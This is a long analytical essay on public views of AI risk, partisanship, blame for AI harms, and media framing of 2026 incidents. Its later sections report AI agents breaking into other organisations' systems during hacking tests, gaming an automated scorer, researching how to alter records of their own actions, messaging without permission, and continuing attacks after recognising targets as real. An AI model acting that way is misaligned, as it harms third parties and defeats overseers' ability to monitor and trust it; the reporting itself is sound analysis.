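Critics who question the AI companies' credibility most often point to self-interest. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that companies spending enormous sums on AI need the public to believe it is enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He suggests that such a technology would also seem capable of everyday office work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering going public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real and that the speakers may not intend to sell anything.

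Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

The critics have some good examples. *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an April 2026 column in The Straits Times, recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model because it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI later released it, and the main result was more curiosity about the company. The column also cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers were more persuasive when they admitted weaknesses in their case, especially with educated or sceptical audiences. A company that admits its product is dangerous might therefore gain trust that helps it sell the product.

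Anthropic has even put the danger in an advertisement. Playtech's *Creatorul Claude sugerează într-o reclamă că AI-ul ar putea ucide omenirea* (2026) describes a film shown during a World Cup match in July, in which a voice asks who will apply the brakes if AI gets out of control. A cemetery then appears, and the film ends with a hopeful slogan about asking hard questions. Altman said he first took it for a parody. Anthropic evidently thinks a reputation for caution is good for business, but its caution could still be sincere, just as an organic farmer who advertises the dangers of pesticides can also fear them.

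Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch may mean that the warnings help sales, that speakers give them in order to help sales, or that the danger is invented. Serazio argues only that the warnings help sales. Researchers could test this by showing investors or business customers a company's extinction warning and asking what they would pay for its shares or software. Evidence that the speakers are sincere would count against Seymour, but it wouldn't refute Serazio, who allows that sincere people can advertise by accident.

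### Telling worry from marketing

The warnings don't come mainly from people with something to sell, which suggests they aren't only marketing. Bengio and many other academics have given them, and Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, while still working at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which nobody would expect a marketer to volunteer.

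If the warnings were marketing, people should also sound more worried in public than they are in private. But Coxon wrote in his resignation post, translated into Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. If true, this would be strong evidence against the marketing theory, but so far it rests largely on one former employee's account of conversations that outsiders can't check.

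What people do can be better evidence of sincerity than what they say, but only if sincere people would be much more likely to do it than insincere ones. Suppose you think a speaker who warns about AI is equally likely to be sincere or just selling a product. If 80% of sincere company leaders and 60% of insincere ones would give an interview about extinction, an interview should raise your estimate that the speaker is sincere only from 50% to 57%. If 5% of sincere employees but only 0.5% of insincere ones would resign just before receiving their shares, such a resignation should raise your estimate from 50% to 91%. These figures are invented, but they show why a rare and expensive act can outweigh several interviews.

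Coxon's resignation comes closest to such an act, because he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably received their shares.

But Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. If extinction warnings attract investors, as Serazio thinks, Coxon's post may have made those shares more valuable. If warnings lead to strict regulation, he may have lost money on them as well as on the shares he gave up by resigning. He also gained an enormous audience, which can be valuable in itself. Even so, someone who cared mainly about money probably would not have resigned just before receiving shares. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that Amodei, who has not resigned, is sincere.

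A delayed release is harder to interpret because it costs a company sales, but scarcity also makes people want the product more, as with GPT-2. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, access to its Mythos model, which could find previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. By June it had released a model of the same class to the public, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Two months could have been enough time both to fix the worst flaws and to build interest. The delay would have been more convincing if it had lasted long enough for rivals to take Anthropic's customers, or if Anthropic hadn't publicised it with a video.

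Turning down powerful customers is also an ambiguous sign of what a company's leaders believe. Anthropic angered the Trump administration in early 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The refusal put government business at risk, but Anthropic's high place in the reputation ranking suggests that a principled image may win other customers. The dispute was also about misuse by governments, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders fear extinction.

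A speaker with an interest can still be right, and people who play down the danger have interests too. The News International reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous". Nvidia sells the chips AI companies use, so Huang profits if AI expands without restrictions. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should discount Huang's reassurances too, and look for evidence that depends on neither of them.

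### Are warnings becoming partisan?

When people hear a politician talk about AI, knowing the speaker's party can be enough for them to decide whether to believe the statement. Most don't weigh evidence of the speaker's sincerity. Party cues, which are elite cues from one's own party, may explain a reversal in American opinion.

In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Confidence among all adults stayed at about 46%, so the national figure doesn't show the change. These results come from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports a survey of 5,154 people. The researchers recruited participants from online panels, not at random, and weighted the results to match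 the population.

OpenAI's reputation has changed in a similar way. Its score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, according to Axios, and 12 points higher in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) notes that the shift coincided with a new administration that has promoted AI, cut regulation and reversed earlier federal oversight. Trump's support for AI might have won over some Republicans who had no firm view of it and turned some Democrats against it.

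The timing fits a party cue but doesn't prove one. Democrats may instead have seen more to dislike in AI over those two years. In the summer of 2026, 66% of Democrats expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs, compared with 50% of Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In AP-NORC's survey, only 12% of Americans said they were very likely to believe information because it came from someone they agreed with politically. This is weak evidence against party cues, because people may follow a cue without noticing it or be reluctant to admit it.

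Republicans have not turned against AI regulation, though we would also expect them to if they were taking their views of AI wholesale from Trump. They can apparently have more confidence in AI and still want rules for it. Rutgers University found that 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted AI strictly regulated. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Republicans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 53% in early 2026 to 58% that summer. The rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a fall.

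The parties were also close on risk in October 2025, when Eom and colleagues found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. A year later, ABC's poll found a 16-point gap between the parties on whether there was a high risk of extinction. Trump had dismissed the warnings as a hoax between the two polls, but the figures can't show that he widened the gap, because the pollsters asked about different risks and Democrats may have been more worried about extinction all along.

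Liberals and conservatives differed little in how they rated AI scientists in early 2025. Liberals rated them 0.28 points higher on Walter and colleagues' five-point scale, down from 0.48 a year earlier. The gap for climate scientists in 2023 was 1.32. Dror Walter, the lead author, said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

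The warnings of September 2026 may change that. The full title of *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* indicates that when scientists speak about the risks of a controversial subject, it affects how people see their politics and credibility. A Republican who hears Trump call extinction a hoax, and then hears a professor warn of it, might decide that the professor is a Democrat and discount everything else she says about AI. Walter and colleagues could find out whether this is happening by repeating their survey. But Republican leaders don't all agree with Trump. Bannon backed a ban on superintelligence in 2025, and in 2026 he backed talks with China about a pause, so a Republican who trusts both men has heard opposite cues.

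## Does the public fear misuse more than carelessness?

Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. Pollsters have rarely asked them to compare criminals with careless companies, though, so it's unclear which they fear more.

An AI system can cause harm for at least four reasons. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses the system to do harm. Developer carelessness causes harm when a company skips precautions it knows about or could easily have learned about. Developer ignorance causes harm when nobody understands the system well enough to foresee what it will do. Competitive pressure can lead a company to skip precautions it would prefer to take, because it expects to lose business to less careful rivals.

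### One accident, four causes

Suppose that an AI agent runs a city's waterworks. One night it adds far too much chlorine to the water, and 300 people fall ill. Each of the four causes could explain the accident:

- Misuse: a sacked employee logs in and orders the overdose.
- Carelessness: the developer knew that the agent misread faulty sensors but didn't fix the problem.
- Ignorance: the agent passed every test that anyone knew how to run, then did something in an unusual situation that its developer still can't explain.
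- Competitive pressure: the developer wanted two more months for testing, but a rival was about to win the city's contract, so it released the agent early.

The causes can also combine. Suppose the developer releases the agent two months early to beat its rival and leaves out a check on who is giving the orders to save time. The sacked employee gets in with an old password and asks for a higher dose. The agent then, for reasons nobody understands, turns off the alarm that would have alerted the night shift. The local newspaper would probably report that a vengeful ex-employee had poisoned the water. That would be true, but releasing the agent later, including the check or understanding the agent better might also have prevented the illnesses.

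Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made a similar point in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which divides the dangers into accidents, misuse and structure. Structure means the circumstances in which people build and use AI, such as rivalry between companies or countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who think only about accidents and misuse look at the last step before the harm and overlook what made it likely. In the waterworks case, the last step is the employee's order, and the race for the contract is structural.

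Carelessness and ignorance both count as accidents in this division. Separating them helps when assigning blame, because a careless developer could have prevented the harm and an ignorant one perhaps could not.

### People or machines?

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. More respondents chose humans using AI, by 52% to 33%. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

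Respondents had to choose between the two dangers, so their answers don't show how much either one worried them. A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults that month found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others, so some must have worried about both. A large share of Americans also think other countries could use AI models to harm people, according to CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*.

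Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, covered a wider range of dangers. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, describes its survey of 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants read about 16 possible problems, one at a time and in random order, and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4. These are some of the results, with an interpretation of who or what would cause each harm:

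| Rank | Worry | Likely cause of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | People who want to deceive the public |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | Criminals and some marketers |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Governments |
| 4 | Loss of jobs | Employers, often under pressure from competitors |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Armed forces |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Developers who rely on biased data or flawed assumptions |
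| 13 | Superintelligence | An AI system that nobody can control, or one person who controls it |

The top three, all forms of misuse, scored clearly higher than the bottom 12. Most of the other differences in rank are too small to rely on, so bias may not really worry people more than superintelligence does. Every item averaged more than 2 ("somewhat concerned") except the possibility that AI systems suffer, which came last.

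The ranking may have less to do with bad intentions than it seems to. Misinformation and scams were already common in 2025, so people may have rated them highly because they had encountered them. Autonomous weapons also involve deliberate harm and are more frightening than scams, but they ranked sixth. To separate the effects of intent and familiarity, researchers would need to compare deliberate and accidental harms that are equally common and serious.

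### Where is the careless company?

Neither Quinnipiac's question nor the comparison in the CBS poll mentions companies that skip safety tests. A respondent who fears such companies could answer Quinnipiac's question either way. They might choose autonomous agents because a badly tested agent can harm people without being told to, or humans because they think the companies' managers are harming humanity to make money.

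Many people distrust the motives of those who run AI companies. In the May poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, 78% said AI companies encouraged the use of AI to gain power for themselves. But a company's motives don't determine how carefully it tests its products.

Other poll questions don't specify what would cause the harm. When most Americans told ABC News that there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, some may have imagined a criminal using a chatbot, and others an AI agent hacking without being told to. Even questions about AI companies may be about how AI is used. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that Americans had little confidence in AI companies to ensure that AI "will be used in appropriate ways". A company could meet that standard by barring criminals from using its product, even if it had hardly tested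 the product before selling it.

The September Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to measuring concern about carelessness. The Straits Times reports that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. These answers don't show what respondents thought the companies had failed to do. A respondent could have been thinking of a company that lets fraudsters use its model, one that ignores its own test results, or one that releases a system it doesn't understand.

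Most respondents to the survey by Eom and colleagues expected AI to have harmful unintended consequences, but the researchers didn't ask whether carelessness or ignorance would cause them. Far fewer respondents agreed (15%) than disagreed (49%) that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way.

When people describe the dangers of AI in their own words, they don't always start with deliberate misuse. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and inaccurate output was among the main reasons they gave. That is a complaint about the product rather than its misuse. The finding is weak evidence about advanced AI, since "unsafe" can mean anything from a wrong answer about a medicine to the end of the world, but it suggests that misuse comes first in some polls partly because pollsters offer it as an answer.

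The trust measure in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* relates to ignorance because it covers developers' control over their systems, but it combines this with their motives. A pollster could separate the causes by describing the same accident to four groups, telling each group a different cause, and asking how worried they are that it will happen.

### Which failures people notice

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 960 Americans each imagined using a chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 scenarios, based mostly on real incidents, to illustrate 12 ways AI systems fail. In one, Waso invents a law that lets you move your fence two feet into your neighbour's garden. In another, you ask about a sick dog, and Waso recommends putting it down and lists clinics that will do it. Some participants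 read only about the task, and others also read what went wrong.

Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that came from earlier choices about design and release, such as how the developer collected and used data. For example, if Waso prints a private person's address, the user sees the address but not the decision to train the model on it.

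This pattern could make carelessness hard for the public to notice. When a company skips a test, outsiders usually see nothing until something goes wrong, and then they see only the faulty answer or the person who exploited the fault. However, Li and colleagues studied everyday chatbot problems, not loss of control over advanced AI. Only about 20 people read each version of a scenario, so the study shows broad patterns more reliably than differences between individual failures.

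Li and colleagues had four experts in responsible AI check each scenario, and the experts had trouble identifying causes too. In seven of the 24 scenarios, at least half the experts disputed the researchers' intended cause, or at least three identified another plausible one. In one of these seven, players of a text adventure game swap tricks for making it write sexual stories about children. The researchers intended it as an example of a use that the developer hadn't anticipated, but the experts also saw malicious use and a failure of the safeguards. Newspaper readers are unlikely to find the single cause of a real accident if specialists can't agree on one for a paragraph-long story.

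Many participants thought that governments, companies, users and the public all had to help address the risks. Li and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that appear to conflict. Lima and colleagues found that when an algorithm harms someone, people overwhelmingly blame its developers or users. David and colleagues found that Americans assign more responsibility for governing AI to governments and individuals than to corporations. Both findings can be true, because people may blame a company for an accident and still think the government is responsible for preventing the next one.

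### Does human-like language shift the blame?

Journalists often write that an AI system "decided" or "wanted" to do something. Critics worry that this shifts blame from the developer to the system. Many people seem willing to blame the system. Eom and colleagues found that 65% of Americans agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, although only 20% thought such systems could tell right from wrong. At least 45% therefore agreed with the first statement but not the second. Some of them may have taken "systems" to include the companies behind them, since it is unclear how anyone would punish a chatbot.

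Describing AI in human terms doesn't seem to be the reason, at least in the short run. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 718 Americans to read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half the versions described the systems in human terms. One of these said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while its counterpart referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

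Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was for the harm in short stories. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like language on any of the three rankings.

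A further 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. They didn't shift blame towards or away from users or developers. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results on blame for developers were about 3.3 times as likely if the articles had no effect as if they had one, which is only moderate evidence of no effect. The change in confidence in testing was 37 times as likely if the articles had an effect as if they had none.

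That last result is less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the articles and had no comparison for this group in the main analysis. People may have given more doubtful answers the second time because of how the questions were worded. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times. If the loss of confidence is real, warnings may make people doubt that developers know how to make AI safe without making them blame developers more. That would fit a belief that developers are ignorant better than a belief that they are careless.

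The ranking also grouped the company that builds a chatbot with the restaurant that installs it, and it left out pressure from a competitor's launch as a possible cause of rushed work by both. The experiment measured the effect of a single reading session, so years of headlines about what AI "wants" could still matter.

### Why deliberate harm may attract more attention

Psychologists have good evidence that people treat deliberate harm differently from unintended harm. In experiments by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013), participants read about a company boss whose bad investment cost his employees money. Those who learned that he did it on purpose thought the employees had suffered more, although the loss was the same. People also tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than a failure to act with the same result, and carelessness is often a failure to act, such as not running a test.

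People can, however, judge harm to be intentional even when the person who caused it was only indifferent to it. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003), participants read about a company chairman who approves a new programme after hearing that it will harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make a profit. Most participants (82%) said that he had harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. If an AI company knew of a danger and released its product anyway, people might therefore see the resulting harm as intentional, especially if emails showing what the company knew became public.

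These tendencies may explain the AI polls, but this is only conjecture, because the experiments asked people to judge harm that someone had already done, while the polls asked what they feared. A culprit with a motive makes a story easier to tell, and fraudsters and dictators were familiar long before AI. But people also know stories about other dangers, such as *The Terminator*, about a machine with no human villain, and *Jurassic Park*, about a careless company. If familiar stories decided what people feared, carelessness should rank fairly high among their fears.

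Courts can also find it easier to hold the person most directly involved responsible. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had turned off the car's emergency braking while the computer was driving, to prevent erratic braking, and had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case shows how a crash involving a known weakness in a company's precautions can lead to only one person's conviction. It doesn't show that the public ignored Uber's part,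 because criminal law demands strong proof against a particular defendant.

### Do people underrate carelessness?

People who think carelessness gets too little attention can point out that most misuse depends on a developer's choices. A fraudster can clone a voice only because someone released a tool that doesn't require the speaker's consent. A few companies build the most capable systems, which hundreds of millions of people use, so one developer's precaution can prevent harm that the police would otherwise have to pursue case by case. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the public often overlooks these choices.

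Misuse already hurts people, so someone who ranks scams above superintelligence may be describing the present accurately. Experts share many of the same worries. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, more than half thought that false information and authoritarian control deserved substantial or extreme concern. Americans haven't overlooked developers either. Most support independent safety standards, and Walter and colleagues found that they rate AI scientists poorly on avoiding unintended consequences.

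Nobody knows how much harm each cause will do, so nobody can say whether the public gives carelessness the right weight. But if people are overlooking a cause, it is more likely to be ignorance or competitive pressure than carelessness. Most Americans already want companies to take more precautions, but it takes more knowledge of the field to see that a conscientious company might not know which precautions would work, or might be unable to take them without falling behind its rivals.

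### A different remedy for each cause

The disagreement matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another:

| Cause | Main remedy | In the waterworks case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Restrict access to dangerous capabilities | Let only vetted staff change the chemical doses | An agent can still fail without a criminal's help |
| Carelessness | Safety standards, inspections and liability | Make the developer fix known faults or pay for the damage | Inspectors need tests that can find the fault |
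| Ignorance | Research before deployment | Find out why the agent turns off alarms before selling it | Research may take years and still fail |
| Competitive pressure | Agreements between competitors, or one rule for all | Give every developer the same two months for testing | A company that breaks the agreement can gain from it |

A traditional legal test for negligence shows why liability deals better with carelessness than with the last two causes. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand held that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose another test of the waterworks agent would cost $500,000 and cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The test would reduce the expected damage by $1 million, twice its cost, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

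If the developer has to pay for any accident, it also has a financial reason to run the test. But suppose the delay would lose it $5 million in sales to a rival. Skipping the test would then save it $5.5 million and add only $1 million to the damages it expects to pay, so the threat of being sued wouldn't be enough to make it run the test. If every developer had to run the same test, none would lose sales to another, and the test would again cost the developer only $500,000. This is why Amodei's proposal that companies agree on common safety standards is attractive, although the companies would have to trust each other or let somebody check that they comply.

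The calculation is impossible for developer ignorance, because nobody can estimate the 1%. A legislature could make developers pay for all the harm their systems do, whether or not they could have foreseen it, which would give them a reason to do research or delay a release. But this wouldn't deter them from risking a disaster so large that they couldn't pay for it, or one that left nobody to sue.

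Developers and their critics also have incentives to favor different explanations. A developer would usually rather blame a criminal than its own testing, and if no criminal was involved, it may say that the failure was impossible to foresee. Its critics have an equally strong incentive to say that the failure was obvious in advance. An investigator who wants to tell carelessness from ignorance has to find out what the engineers knew before the accident and which warnings they set aside, and most of the records that would show this belong to the company.

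## How were the AI agent incidents of 2026 explained to the public?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The companies, outside investigators, officials and journalists gave five kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What it draws attention to | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
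| Hostile act | An attacker and a victim | The people who built the attacker's tools |
| Rogue machine | What the AI agent did | The people who gave it the task and the means |
| Misconfigured test | A setting that somebody got wrong | Who should have checked it, and why the agent attacked |
| Careless company | Precautions the developer skipped | Whether those precautions would have been enough |
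| Limits of understanding | Behaviour that nobody can yet predict | Precautions the developer already knew about |

Several of these can be true of the same incident, as in the waterworks example, but a headline usually has room for only one.

### OpenAI's changing account

Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, announced the first break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a "campaign" by an "attacker" using AI agents, and suggested that the attacker had either removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely available model that had none. The company had reported the campaign to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the break-in one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

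On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A hostile act had been the obvious explanation, and even OpenAI had not suspected itself. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected.

The next day OpenAI (2026) published a statement whose title described OpenAI and Hugging Face as partnering "to address" the incident. It said that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a hacking test called ExploitGym and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The word "hyperfocused" makes the fault sound like too much effort. OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure everything the models could do. But it also presented the incident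 as proof of the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and recommended such models to security teams, which fits the criticism that AI warnings are a sales pitch.

Eight days later, Fortune (2026) told its readers that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". That is hard to reconcile with the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, extracts of which OpenAI published on 26 August. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and that Hugging Face had nothing to do with its task. Another called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and declined to join.

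OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, lists faults in both the models and the company. The models had cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on this test. It estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had also noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in July did not recognise the significance of the messages.

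OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". Within five weeks, its explanation had changed from models trying too hard to a failure by both the models and the people supervising them. It also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. That is a fair description of the danger, but it makes one company's mistakes sound like a lesson for everyone.

### What the outside investigators could examine

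OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that the usual account of their motive was wrong.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Journalists had generally written that they did it to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact with each other. Their messages show that they expected the scorer to check *how* they had got the answers, though OpenAI's version made no such check.

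The difference between cheating and hiding it matters for how far people can supervise such systems. A student who already has the exam answers and breaks in to learn how to deceive the examiner has started covering his tracks as well as cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale.

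The investigators could say much less about OpenAI. The company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and its own investigation and planned remedies were outside their remit. They could therefore explain why the agents attacked, but not why nobody had stopped the messages that a team had seen in May. Most of what the public knows about the company's mistakes comes from the company itself.

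OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis. They also admitted worrying that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

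### One report, several headlines

Three news outlets covered OpenAI's technical report on the day it came out. Forlini's headline in Fortune referred to a "rogue AI attack". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made OpenAI the subject. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* was about the agents but said when the behavior formed, so a reader could work out that OpenAI had two months to notice.

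OpenAI's report supports all three headlines. On its own, Fortune's might make readers wonder whether anyone can control AI, and Axios' whether anyone can trust OpenAI. The articles were less one-sided than the headlines. Forlini called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and noted that the company had not published the instructions it gave the agents. CyberScoop reported that a monitoring tool had flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but the test run continued, and OpenAI took the affected service offline only after it failed on 4 July.

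Officials mostly blamed OpenAI. State attorneys general accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its model attacked another company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August over what his office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Attorneys general enforce consumer protection and data privacy laws, and they can take a company to court but not a model, so they had a professional reason to blame the company. They also did so before OpenAI had published its own account of what went wrong.

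A journalist can turn an accusation against a company back into a story about a machine. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* covers a letter dated 3 August, led by Bird and signed by 15 Republican attorneys general. They accused OpenAI of letting its model into other networks and demanded that the company preserve its records, including any notes the agent had left for future versions of itself. The headline mentions the notes but not the accusation of bad management.

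Some security specialists thought the incident was less novel than either version suggested. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that its lasting lessons, isolating any system that runs untrusted code and limiting what stolen passwords can unlock, are "older than the headline." It describes the attacker's speed and independence as new, but not its methods. This account is useful to anyone who runs a network, but it does little to explain why the agents attacked.

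These headlines aren't a representative sample, so they can't show which explanation most people saw. A researcher could find out by sorting many articles by who or what gets the blame, much as Allaham and colleagues sorted earlier coverage by the kind of harm it mentioned.

### A broken cage or an open door?

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. It explained the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a "misunderstanding" with the contractor that built the tests, the models did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up rather than the model, calling this "closer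 to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test.

The press coverage shows how much a headline can add to a story. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) begin with almost the same words, but only Chan's headline mentions a cage. Defense One wrote in the subheading of *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) that the models were "inadvertently given access to the internet", which is almost the opposite of breaking out.

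By Anthropic's account, Chan's headline was wrong, because internet access was open and the company saw no deliberate attempt to escape. The headline would have fit OpenAI's incident better, since those agents exploited a software flaw to get out.

But open access only explains how the models reached other people's systems. In one of the three incidents, a model called Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In all four, it eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning, and it carried on. In another incident, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, concluded that it was in a simulation, and published the software. Anthropic reported both facts in July, so a careful reader already had reason to doubt that the set-up was mainly at fault.

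The term "misconfiguration" also doesn't identify who should have prevented the error. Anthropic went further by listing checks that it and the contractor could each have made, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran. It then promised to make the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That was generous, but Anthropic still didn't say who had been responsible.

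Anthropic changed its explanation twice. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task, as well as the security failure it had already cited. Its July explanation had relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. In a fuller assessment published later, Anthropic said of that explanation that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

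The assessment rests partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the third incident, in which its newest model stopped after concluding that its target was real. But when researchers restarted that model in the same way, it continued the attack in most runs, so Anthropic now thinks the good behaviour may have been luck. The company also found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

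In July, the public could read a headline that exaggerated the escape or a company statement that was too lenient about the models' behavior. The headline was wrong about what happened, but it at least suggested that something might be wrong with the model. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if someone had cut off internet access as planned.

### Blaming the contractor

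The contractor was Irregular, a start-up that tests models for several leading AI companies. In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also hacked another company. Gold's article, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, opens by adding Meta to the list of companies "with AI agents going rogue". A few lines later, it quotes Meta blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that "inadvertently" gave the model internet access. The short article doesn't explain how a rogue agent and a misconfigured test fit together.

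Meta named the contractor in its explanation but didn't say whether it had checked the contractor's work. Meta also said more about how the model got online than about what the model did there. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites a source who said the model had made changes to the other company's internal systems.

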